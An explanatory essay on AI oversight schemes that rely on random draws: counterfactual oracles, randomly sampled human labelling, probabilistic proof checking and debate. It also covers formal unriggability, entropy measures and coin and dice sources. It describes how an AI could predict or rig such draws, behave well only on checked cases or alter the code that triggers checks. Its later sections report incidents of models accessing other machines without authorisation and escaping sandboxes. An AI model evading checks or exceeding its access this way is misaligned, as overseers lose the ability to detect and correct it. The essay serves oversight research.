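# Keeping Safety-Critical Random Events Outside an AI's Influence

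## Oversight schemes that rest on a random event

Developers and operators oversee an AI system by examining some of what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. They cannot examine everything, because a model may answer millions of questions a day or produce work so long that an expert would need months to read it carefully. Reading an answer can also disturb the thing being examined, because people act on what they read. Several schemes from AI safety research and theoretical computer science therefore leave part of the decision to chance. A coin flip, or its electronic equivalent, determines whether people will read an answer, which case a human will label, or which step of a computation someone will recheck. The random event on which such a scheme depends is its safety draw.

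A safety draw must be unpredictable, meaning that the AI cannot guess the outcome better than the stated odds allow, and unriggable, meaning that nothing the AI does can shift those odds. A draw can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A forecaster may predict rain without being able to cause it, and someone who loads a die changes the odds even if the next throw still surprises them.

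A computer usually makes the draw in several steps. An entropy source, which consists of a physical process (often electrical noise) and the circuit that reads it, supplies raw bits. These tend to be biased or correlated, so a function called an extractor condenses them into a shorter string of nearly uniform bits. That string is the seed for a deterministic generator, an algorithm that expands it into as many bits as the software requests. Finally, a piece of code turns the generator's bits into a decision. To check one answer in a hundred, for instance, it might draw a whole number from 0 to 99 and order a check whenever the number is 0. Anyone who learns the seed can reproduce all the later steps. It is also possible to control the decision by altering the final piece of code, without tampering with the entropy source.

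### Hiding the answer: the counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. It can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within the week. Investors lose confidence, and the company fails because of the prediction. If the system's reward depends on accuracy, an answer that makes itself come true earns the same reward as one that was already true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the harsher assumption that at least one possible answer would lead the users to release the oracle from its confinement, and that release would bring it the highest reward available.

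Their remedy, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows. Users ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, and the oracle outputs a number o. A random event E, the "erasure", then happens or fails to happen; its probability is small. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read o. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits until the true value of F is known and pays the oracle a score S(F, o). Writing I_E for a quantity that equals 1 when E happens and 0 when it does not, the reward is

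R = I_E · S(F, o).

The score must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². The expected reward is then P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E], where 𝔼 stands for expected value. As long as the oracle cannot influence the draw, P(E) is constant and only the second factor matters. In the erased cases nobody has read o, so F cannot depend on it, and the best answer is 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F when the prediction stays unread. An answer designed to persuade people to release the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is already fixed at zero whenever people see the answer.

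Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on 26 fictional companies, numbered i = 1 to 26. After an erasure, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If investors and customers see the prediction, the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. So a company that would have made 6 after an erasure, and for which the oracle predicts 6, makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error went to zero in those episodes. It could not do so in the episodes where people read the answer, because under these rules actual profits are 30% above every correct counterfactual forecast. An oracle graded on published answers would have settled on the prediction that confirms itself, which for the same company is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual design gives up accuracy about the world in which people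 read the forecast, but it ensures that the oracle gains nothing by inflating the forecast.

Everitt and colleagues describe the same scheme as a coin flip between a read mode, where the reward is always zero, and a reward mode, where the system earns 1 or −1 but nobody sees its answer. So when the system has a reason to influence the world, it cannot use its answer to do so.

If the oracle could predict the coin, then on every question where it foresaw no erasure, all answers would earn the same zero, and the reward would give it no reason to be accurate or to refrain from manipulation. Its graded answers could still be perfect, so overseers would not see the problem in the grades. A different problem arises if the oracle can shift P(E), because it can then raise its expected reward by changing how often it is graded as well as by improving its graded answers. Whether it gains from more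 or fewer erasures depends on the scoring rule. Under minus squared error, no graded answer scores above zero, so an oracle does best by avoiding grading altogether. With rewards of 1 and −1, an oracle that is confident of being right does best by causing erasures, and its users would hardly ever see an answer.

The scheme depends on what people do after an erasure as well as on the coin. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Users must also not put an erased question to a second oracle. The first oracle might anticipate that they will read the second one's answer, in which case its forecast would no longer describe a world without predictions.

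### Labelling a random subset: counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, arrived at a similar mechanism for a more practical reason: to reduce the human attention that oversight requires. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the now-historical wiki Arbital, he describes an autonomous system that sometimes consults a person when it needs feedback. It does so at random, with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and the person can take hours to think. Whether or not the person is consulted, the system predicts what they would say if they were, and acts on that prediction. A system that made a million such decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times a day. The Future of Life Institute's grant page for the work, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, lists a recommended amount of $50,000.

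A companion piece, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, presents the scheme as ordinary supervised learning with the steps reordered. Developers normally collect and label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it, after which the cases it meets drift away from those it learned from. Under counterfactual oversight, the system decides each case first. People then label a small share chosen at random from all the cases, and the system keeps learning from those labels while it works. If the learner cannot predict the random draw, it cannot treat the labelled cases differently from the others, so good behaviour on the labelled cases is evidence of good behaviour on the rest. For example, a learner that errs on 2% of all cases will on average err on 2% of the labelled ones.

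A learner that could foresee the draw would invalidate this inference. It could work carefully on the ten cases a day that a person will see and do anything it liked on the other 999,990. If it could instead tilt the draw towards its better work, the overseers would get accurate labels for an unrepresentative sample, and training would correct only the mistakes that still appeared in that sample.

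Christiano did not expect this to matter much in practice. He wrote that he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure generator to choose training cases, and valued the scheme mainly as a model of an extreme case. More recent evidence weakens that judgement. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that current models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Detecting a test from its contents is much easier than predicting a random number generator, but models' ability to do so makes it more attractive to select cases at random after the work is done. Those cases contain no signs that they will be selected, so a model could identify them in advance only by predicting the draw.

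Wei Dai (2019) explained in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the two proposals are essentially the same. "Erasure" is another name for selecting an episode for training, and the automatic score is the training loss. Hiding the answer prevents the oracle's output from influencing whoever or whatever produces the correct label, and giving zero reward in the remaining episodes amounts to learning nothing from them. The proposals differ in emphasis, as Armstrong and O'Rourke hide answers to stop them from becoming self-fulfilling, while Christiano samples cases to save labour.

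Wei Dai also listed problems that remain even with a perfect draw. Training might yield a system that pursues something other than low error on the current episode, or one whose forecasts favour a hostile party that it expects to seize the reward signal. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the grader is itself a physical system, so the oracle's loss is not independent of what the oracle does. Wei Dai had argued that a simple, secure grader rules out such tampering, but later added a note to the post recording a change of mind.

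### From a real coin to a hypothetical one

Later work on oracles has mostly dropped the physical draw. In the design of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses for planning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a predictive model to simulate a world in which nobody sees its predictions. It concludes that this is probably insufficient, because other AI systems in that world may anticipate a prediction, which would then still have an influence, so the simulated world should contain no powerful AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It similarly suggests writing such an assumption into the question, as in "how likely is this event if the answer has no influence on reality?"

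In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues rely on training instead. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its deployed answers never feed back into its training, so it is never rewarded for what its answers cause. They prove that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question of what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone who asks it intends to read the answer, so the premise is false and the answer describes the wrong world. In the example of the 26 companies, the forecast is 6 but the profit is 7.8. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen when people do read the answer. More than one answer may then be self-confirming, so the oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical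 rule, which leaves it no choice in what to report.

If the model is only asked to assume that the random event happened, nobody can rig the event. But when answers are really erased, they can be graded against what happens when nobody reads them. A premise helps only if the model has learned to treat it as true, and this is never tested against an outcome. The scheme therefore relies on the model's training instead of the random number generator.

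Christiano's version of the idea still relies on a random draw. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a protocol in which one model, the solver, submits answers and a second, the auditor, flags those it believes are wrong. A judge, such as a human, reviews every flagged answer and reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ, so every submitted answer has at least that chance of review whatever the auditor does. Both models can lose reward if one of these random reviews finds a mistake, so the auditor can't avoid risk by staying silent. If the models could predict which unflagged answers would be reviewed, the auditor could safely stay silent about the rest. If they could lower the review rate, the minimum chance of review would no longer be ρ.

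### Checking random steps of a computation

The third family of schemes is older than modern AI. In an interactive proof, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. In the simplest form of checking, the verifier uses randomness to choose which steps of the prover's work to recheck. Suppose the prover writes out a long computation in which 5% of the steps are wrong, and the verifier rechecks 60 steps, each picked independently and at random. A single check misses the errors with probability 0.95, so all 60 miss them with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. This probability is the same for a billion steps as for a thousand, provided the share of wrong steps is the same.

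| Share of steps that are wrong | Chance that 20 checks miss them all | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 4.6% | 0.00002% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

If the prover knows the 60 positions beforehand, it can make those steps correct, put its errors elsewhere and escape detection every time. If it knows only half the positions, it faces 30 checks it can't anticipate, and its chance of escape rises from 4.6% to 21%. A prover that can bias the draw doesn't need to know any position in advance. If it can discard an unfavourable draw and have another without being detected, ten draws give it a 38% chance of getting at least one set of checks that misses all its errors, and a hundred give it a 99% chance.

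*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) shows that a verifier without randomness gains nothing from asking questions. Its questions are determined by the claim and the earlier answers, so the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as a written certificate. Such a verifier can check only the problems in the class NP, those for which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, as a completed sudoku is. If the verifier can flip coins and tolerates a small chance of error, interactive proofs extend to PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. If the verifier must never accept a false claim, however, interactive proofs cover only NP, even with coins.

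Arora and Barak illustrate the point with a woman who claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, a sceptic flips a coin to decide how to arrange two unmarked cups, and they repeat this 50 times. If she lacks the ability, she guesses right every time with probability 2^−50, less than one in a million billion. If she can see how the coin falls, she passes without tasting anything. A coin that lands "left" 60% of the time weakens the test much less. Always answering "left" would then succeed with a probability of about 8 in a trillion, roughly nine thousand times the chance of passing by guessing with a fair coin.

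In that game the coin must stay secret until she has answered, but a theorem in the same chapter shows that the verifier can replace any proof with secret coins by one, at most two rounds longer, in which it reveals each toss as soon as it is made. The new proof works because the prover cannot foresee later tosses. The order of events therefore matters more than secrecy, and the prover must fix whatever a toss will test before that toss takes place.

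### Debate, and proofs with a single AI

These theorems may not hold for AI oversight, because the only way to check a step may be to ask a person. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the central results on interactive proofs become false once a computation may consult a black box such as human judgement. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids this problem by adding a second AI. Two models argue for opposing claims, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In the 2023 version, a person has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is, and the honest debater does not need vastly more computation than the problem requires.

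In debate, the opponent takes over the search for errors, and the protocol needs no random draw if human judgements are perfectly consistent. But people can judge the same question differently each time they are asked, so the debaters have to simulate chance outcomes using random numbers that neither can control alone. A debater who could predict the numbers could fit its claims to them, and one who could choose them could lead the simulation to a false conclusion through steps that each look proper.

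Debate also assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops the second model and goes back to random checks. This cannot work for every computation, because if the output depends on every human answer being right, a verifier has to check them all. The paper therefore considers only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. As the lower rows of the table show, 60 checks would probably miss a few scattered errors, but such errors cannot change the result of a robust computation. A false result requires more than a fraction ε of wrong answers, and t random checks miss all of those with probability at most (1 − ε)^t.

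In the most efficient of their protocols for robust computations, the prover first commits to a complete list of questions and answers, which fixes the list and lets others check it later. It also proves that the list leads to the claimed output. The verifier then opens a few random positions, a number proportional to 1/ε, and puts those questions to the human or the database itself. If the prover had known the positions before committing, it could have put wrong answers elsewhere in the list.

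In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) replace the cryptographic commitment with a method that works only when the prover is software. The verifier saves a snapshot of the prover's state and restores it before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. They tested the protocol on circuits that take a majority vote over as many as 2^26 (about 67 million) verdicts from a classifier of handwritten digits. The votes were so lopsided that changing about 30% of the verdicts would not have changed the typical result. The verifier needed a median of about 76 checks to push the chance of accepting a false result below 2^−40. The test is a proof of concept on very simple circuits with an unusually wide margin for error. A computation that tolerated only 1% of wrong answers would need nearly 3,000 checks for the same assurance.

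The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not rewind, since it could then keep a record of the questions across restarts. Guan and colleagues also quantify how much more security is needed when a prover can retry. In the proof systems now common in blockchains, the prover derives the verifier's challenges from a hash function and can retry in private until it gets favorable ones. The system they compared with theirs therefore aims for 128 bits of security, which means cheating would take roughly 2^128 units of work. With a live verifier and one attempt per run, they consider 40 bits enough.

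These schemes are still research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate and these proofs, in production.

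## What it means for an event to be outside an AI's influence

Saying that an AI "cannot influence" a coin flip is imprecise. An AI that cannot change the odds might still be able to change what happens if the coin lands heads. An AI with no access to the coin might still know how it will land, or might believe that someone has loaded a fair coin. Each of these would undermine at least one of the oversight schemes, so a designer needs requirements precise enough to test a draw against.

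### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, model an AI as an agent that alternately observes and acts for a fixed number of steps. The complete record of a run is a history, and the agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from the record so far. Every event X has an indicator I_X, a number attached to each complete history: 1 if X happened, 0 if it did not, and something in between if the record leaves the question open. (An unobserved toss of a fair coin gets 1/2 in every history.) The event is unriggable if its expected indicator is the same whatever the agent does:

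𝔼[I_X | h, π] = 𝔼[I_X | h, π′]

for every partial history h and any two policies π and π′.

The condition is stricter than it looks because it has to hold at every h. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and the AI controls a switch that swaps heads and tails. If the AI has to set the switch before the toss, the probability of heads is 1/2 either way. If it can look at the coin first, the event becomes riggable, because when the coin lands tails, the AI can use the switch to change the result to heads.

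*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a switch that does harm even when the agent has to set it before a coin toss. The toss decides which side the agent plays in a chess game and which side must win for it to earn its reward. Normally these are the same side, but flipping the switch reverses which side must win without changing which side the agent plays. White and black are still equally likely to be the side that must win, so an agent that flips the switch has rigged nothing in the formal sense. But it now earns its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

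They therefore define a stronger property for any process by which an agent learns its reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if the right answer depends only on what the environment is like, so that the agent's actions can reveal the answer but cannot create it. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible environment μ, and the agent's belief after a history h must be their average, weighted by how likely each environment then is:

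P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

No such fixed probabilities exist in the chess game, because the reward rule after heads is reversed if the agent flipped the switch. An envelope illustrates the distinction. "Pursue the goal that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" is uninfluenceable. "Pursue the goal that will be in this envelope in an hour" is highly riggable, since the agent can write the goal itself. "Pursue the goal that would have been in it if nobody had switched you on" is also uninfluenceable, because the agent learns nothing about that goal from what it writes.

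A small simulation illustrates how much can be lost by settling for unriggability. An agent on a grid asks one of two parents whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1 point, and loses 0.1 points per move. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the odds are the same whichever one it asks. The father is closer, so the agent learns to ask him. Its expected score is 5.2 points when judged by the father's answer, but only 2.45 when judged by the mother's, which the experimenters treated as correct. An agent designed to follow what the mother would say has an expected score of 5.0.

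Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function. An agent behaves identically under both, so replacing an unriggable process with its uninfluenceable counterpart would not stop the agent from throwing the chess game.

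The chess problem could also arise in the version of the counterfactual oracle that uses a fair coin to choose between a read mode and a reward mode. When the coin selects reward mode, it has to both keep the answer from people and turn on the reward. If the AI could reverse only the connection between the flip and the reward, people would still read half of its answers and it would still earn a reward half the time, but for exactly the answers that people read. Separate counts of read answers and rewards would look normal. The designer therefore has to keep both the flip and everything that follows from it out of the AI's reach.

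### Indifference and low impact

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted unriggable events for indifference methods, which alter an agent's reward to make the agent indifferent to whether a certain event happens, such as someone switching the agent off or replacing its goal. The designer does not have to understand the rest of the reward, which may be too complex for anyone to follow, and the indifference should last however capable the agent becomes.

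One example is a robot at a concert venue. At the entrance, it can give a visitor an "18 and over" wristband, refuse to give one, or ask for identification. It loses a point each time it asks. Half of the visitors are old enough, and judging by appearance gives the right answer two times in three. A human then checks the ID of one visitor in a hundred, chosen at random. If the robot made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses a point. Later, the robot serves drinks. It gains a point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it gives to someone without one.

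If the robot earned points only at the entrance, it would decide by each visitor's appearance. Because it also earns points at the bar, it does best to give everyone a wristband. The human catches a wrongly given wristband for only one visitor in 200, so the robot's expected total is 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it decides by appearance.

One remedy is to reward the robot only for the visitors whom the human checks. As with the counterfactual oracle's erasures, the robot cannot change the chance that its reward counts, so it behaves as if a human were going to check everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. If everybody were checked, the human would take back every wrong wristband and handing out extra ones would lead to no extra drinks, so the robot goes back to judging visitors by appearance.

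Another remedy keeps the rewards at the entrance and changes those at the bar. A drink now earns a point if the human checked the visitor and found a valid ID, loses a point if the human checked and found none, and otherwise counts for nothing. Wristbands no longer affect the bar rewards, so the robot gains nothing by giving out more. This remedy also requires that the robot always consider it possible that the human checked the visitor in front of it. If it knew that no check had taken place, it would have no reason to refuse an underage visitor. For example, if the human had listed the visitors to check a week earlier, the list would be unriggable, but a robot that had read it would have no reason to refuse teenagers who were not on it.

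Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a random event for another purpose, which is to define what the world would be like without the AI. Their AI pursues an ordinary goal u, such as filtering spam, but pays a penalty R for changing the world, so that it maximises

U = u − μR,

where μ now stands for the weight of the penalty. Measuring change requires a baseline, and theirs is the world in which the AI never started. If the AI were certain to start, the probabilities for that world would be undefined. The start signal therefore travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares its forecast of the world given that the signal arrived with its forecast given that it did not. In one version the forecasts cover millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, among them the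 air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange.

This AI knows the result of the draw because it is running, and that knowledge does no harm. But the scheme requires that a blocked signal have no wider significance. If the signal failed only when a war had cut off the electricity, the AI would be comparing the world it affects with a world at war, and it could do serious damage without appearing to change much. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that even an accidental failure is a problem, because people would probably try to turn the AI on again, and the baseline might soon contain an AI.

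Secrecy also matters when two such AIs work together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two low-impact AIs, Alice and Bob, have separate start signals and each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each is penalized only for its impact in worlds where the other failed to start. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so a correct coordinate changes little and each AI will supply it. In reality both signals almost certainly arrive, and the laser hits. But if Alice could observe that Bob was running, it would have to plan for a situation that contradicted its observations, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become undefined.

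### Unpredictability and how to measure it

Nobody can change the digits of pi. If an overseer checked the nth answer whenever the nth decimal digit of pi was 0, every check would be an unriggable event, and about one answer in ten would be checked. But the AI could compute the digits and predict every check.

A measure of unpredictability therefore has to depend on what the guesser knows. Cryptographers use min-entropy for this. Let p be the probability that the AI's best single guess at the outcome is right, averaged over everything it might have learned beforehand. The min-entropy of the draw, given the AI's knowledge, is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of min-entropy for an AI that knows nothing about the result and zero bits for an AI that can read the result in a log.

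Measuring unpredictability by the AI's best guess accounts for failures that are rare but total. Suppose a generator's 128-bit seed leaks in full one time in ten and not at all otherwise. The AI's best guess is right about one time in ten, so the min-entropy is only 3.3 bits. The more familiar Shannon entropy, which averages the uncertainty over all cases, would still be about 115 bits.

Min-entropy does not measure how much computation a guess requires. A million bits from a generator with a 256-bit seed have at most 256 bits of min-entropy, because the seed determines the whole stream. If the stream is unpredictable in practice, it is because working out the seed would take too much computation. This kind of guarantee is called computational, and it fails if someone finds a fast enough way to predict the stream.

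High min-entropy also does not ensure that a check ever takes place. Suppose that software draws a whole number from 0 to 99 and orders a check if the number is below 5. An ideal draw has log₂ 100, or about 6.644, bits of min-entropy. A faulty source that never produces the numbers 0 to 4 but is uniform over the other 95 never triggers a check. Its min-entropy is still log₂ 95, or about 6.570, bits, which is only 0.074 bits below the maximum. Longer numbers do not help, because a 256-bit source that avoids the 5% of values that trigger a check and is uniform over the rest still has about 255.926 bits.

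Min-entropy limits how likely an outcome can be but not how unlikely. If a source falls d bits short of full min-entropy, an event that should have probability q can have a probability of at most 2^d × q. With d = 0.074, the probability of a 5% event can rise only to about 5.3%, but it can fall as low as 1 − 2^d × (1 − q), which in this case is zero. So min-entropy is the right measure for a secret that nobody should guess, such as a seed, but not for a rare check that must sometimes happen.

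What protects the check is a small statistical distance from the ideal draw. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, this is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event:

Δ(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

An event is any set of outcomes, such as "the number is below 5". If a draw is within distance e of ideal, then by definition the probability of every event is within e of its ideal value. The same bound applies to whatever fixed software does with the draw, because the software orders a check exactly when the number falls in the set that triggers one.

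It matters that A can be a large set. One penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein consider takes the largest difference in probability between two forecasts for any single combination of values of their many quantities. Because there are so many combinations, each may have a minute probability, and the penalty could be close to zero even if no combination is possible under both forecasts. The statistical distance between those forecasts would be 1, the maximum.

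The faulty source in the example is at a distance of 0.05 from uniform, which is just enough to eliminate a check that should occur with 5% probability. The same distance would affect a fair coin much less, moving its odds to 55:45 at most. The distance therefore has to be far smaller than the probability of the rarest event that matters.

| Intended rate of checks | Min-entropy shortfall that can eliminate them | Statistical distance that can eliminate them |
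|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.074 bits | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.0145 bits | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 0.000014 bits | 0.00001 |

The last row is the rate at which Christiano suggested consulting a person. Small distances also add up over many draws. If each draw is within e of ideal regardless of the earlier draws, n draws together are within n × e. A million draws a day for ten years, each within 2^−64 of ideal, are together within about 2 × 10^−10. If each is only within one in a billion, the bound reaches 1 in less than three years and then guarantees nothing about the whole sequence.

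For a safety draw, "ideal" has to mean uniform and independent of everything the AI knows, and the draw has to be within distance e of ideal under every policy the AI might follow. The probability of any outcome then differs by at most 2e between any two policies. This approximate version of unriggability is more realistic than the exact one because no physical device is exactly fair.

### Four grades of adversary

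All of these figures depend on what the AI can observe and affect. A designer therefore has to decide what kind of adversary to plan for: an AI that only computes, one that shares a machine with the generator, one that can reach networks or people, or one that writes the code.

An AI that only computes can study the generator's design and look for patterns in past draws, but it cannot touch the equipment. It can only try to predict the draws, and models have become good at finding regularities that people missed. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's AI model Claude worked out the origin of the unexplained seeds in US elliptic-curve standards. Few deployed systems are this confined, because people read their answers and may act on them.

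If the AI runs on the same machine or cluster as the generator, it may be able to read the seed or the result from memory or a log. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that noticed a missing computing resource during an internal task, then logged in to other machines running under the same employee's account. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines but failed. OpenAI saw no good reason for this behavior. It occurred in a rerun, with new safeguards, of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards missed it, and OpenAI judged it to be of low severity. But if one of the machines the model logged in to had kept a seed in a readable file, the model could have used it to predict later draws.

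An AI with access to networks or people can reach remote generators, services that deliver random numbers, and the staff who maintain both. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with a simulated target and a real internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the real-world impact was minimal.

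Overseers can also misjudge which grade of adversary they face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's initial search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

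In September 2026 OpenAI paused training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after an earlier attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI still relies on sandboxed environments to contain models during research, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains. If a safety draw is secure only against an AI inside a sandbox, an AI that escapes may be able to influence it.

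An AI that writes the code could influence the event without any of this access. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and that code could include the line that turns a random number into a decision to check. If the AI altered that line, the bound on statistical distance would no longer apply, because it assumes fixed software. A better physical source of randomness would not help, so the overseers would have to protect the code itself.

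### What the AI believes about the generator

An AI acts on its own estimate of the odds, so a fair random generator may not be enough if the AI believes it is unfair. For all their methods, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the calculations to use the agent's model of the world when that model differs from the true one. For example, a robot that earns rewards only for checked visitors might come to believe, wrongly, that humans check more often when it hesitates. It would then have a reason to hesitate, although the checks were random.

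*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a related difficulty for a model that predicts what would happen if people ignored its output. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer from this premise that a deceptive AI has already taken over. To make the premise more plausible, people could commit beforehand to ignoring the output whenever a true random number generator, perhaps a quantum one, produces a certain number, and then ask the model what happens if that number comes up. A deceptive AI could not make the number come up if the generator is truly random. But the model's only evidence about the world is its observations, and these cannot establish that the generator was truly random. The model may still give weight to the possibility that an AI hacked the generator, or tricked people into thinking they had used a true one.

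How strong this suspicion should be depends on how rare the number is. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the possibility that someone has tampered with the generator so that it always produces the number in question. If an honest generator produces it with probability q, then by Bayes' rule the probability of tampering, given that the number came up, is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × q).

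This is only 0.02% for a fair coin flip, but 1% for q = 1% and 91% for q = 0.001%. Making erasures rare lets people read nearly all the answers, but it also makes each erasure look more like sabotage. A lucky number may even lead the model to suspect that it is in a simulation, where such a convenient result would be less surprising.

If a counterfactual oracle attributes most erasures to a saboteur, it will forecast a world with a saboteur in it. Real erasures would correct this, because the forecasts would score badly if there was no saboteur. A predictor that is only asked to assume the erasure would not be corrected in this way.

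Overseers cannot settle the matter just by telling the AI that the generator is fair. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions falsely told the models that they had no internet access. An AI that knows of such cases has reason to doubt what anyone tells it about its surroundings. Evidence that the AI could verify itself would be more convincing, provided it arrived too late to help the AI predict the draw.

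## Choosing a physical source of randomness

Anyone can watch a coin toss and understand it, but tossing coins by hand produces only about a thousand bits an hour. Electronic sources are far faster, but their users have to trust components they cannot see working. The right source for a safety draw depends on how quickly the overseers need bits, who could observe those bits and what could disturb them.

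### Coins and dice

A tossed coin obeys Newton's laws, so anyone who knew exactly how it left the thumb could work out how it would land. People cannot predict the result because it depends on tiny differences in the throw. In 2007, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery argued that tosses are still slightly biased, because a coin usually wobbles in the air and so spends slightly more time with its starting side up. They predicted that it would land on that side about 51% of the time.

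Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested the prediction with 48 people and 44 kinds of coin. Each person tossed coins in filmed sequences, usually of 100 tosses, catching the coin in the hand and recording each result. They chose the first starting side at random and began each later toss from the side that had just come up. The coins landed on their starting side in 178,079 of 350,757 tosses, or 50.8%. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, so the coins were fair.

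Individual rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, though the four people above 53% had each made fewer than 4,000 tosses. The bias faded with practice and had almost vanished after about 10,000 tosses, or roughly ten hours. The tossers knew what the experiment was testing and might have steered their throws, but Bartoš and colleagues consider this unlikely because of the video recordings and the close match with the physical prediction.

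An AI that can see the starting side can guess a single toss correctly only 50.8% of the time, but the bias matters more for rare events. Suppose people check an answer only if ten tosses in a row come up heads, which would happen once in 1,024 attempts if the tosses were unbiased. If the tosser always starts with tails up, it happens about once in 1,200 attempts, and with the most biased tosser in the study, about once in 9,800. Bartoš and colleagues recommend concealing the starting side when the stakes are high. That stops an onlooker from exploiting the bias, but a tosser who can see the coin could still use it to favor a particular result.

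Dice are quicker than coins, because one roll of a fair six-sided die yields about 2.6 bits. A 256-bit seed therefore takes 100 rolls, compared with about 262 tosses of a coin whose starting side the AI knows. Either method is practical if a deterministic generator then expands the seed, and some election auditors roll dice in public for this purpose. Both are too slow to supply a separate physical draw for each of a million decisions a day. An AI on a network cannot nudge a die, but it may see the result through a camera, and it may be able to influence whoever types the numbers into a computer.

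### Electronic and optical sources

Computers are built to be predictable, so they have to get randomness by measuring something physical. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Tuning in to random numbers* (2009) gives the examples of circuit noise, radioactive decay and variations in timing.

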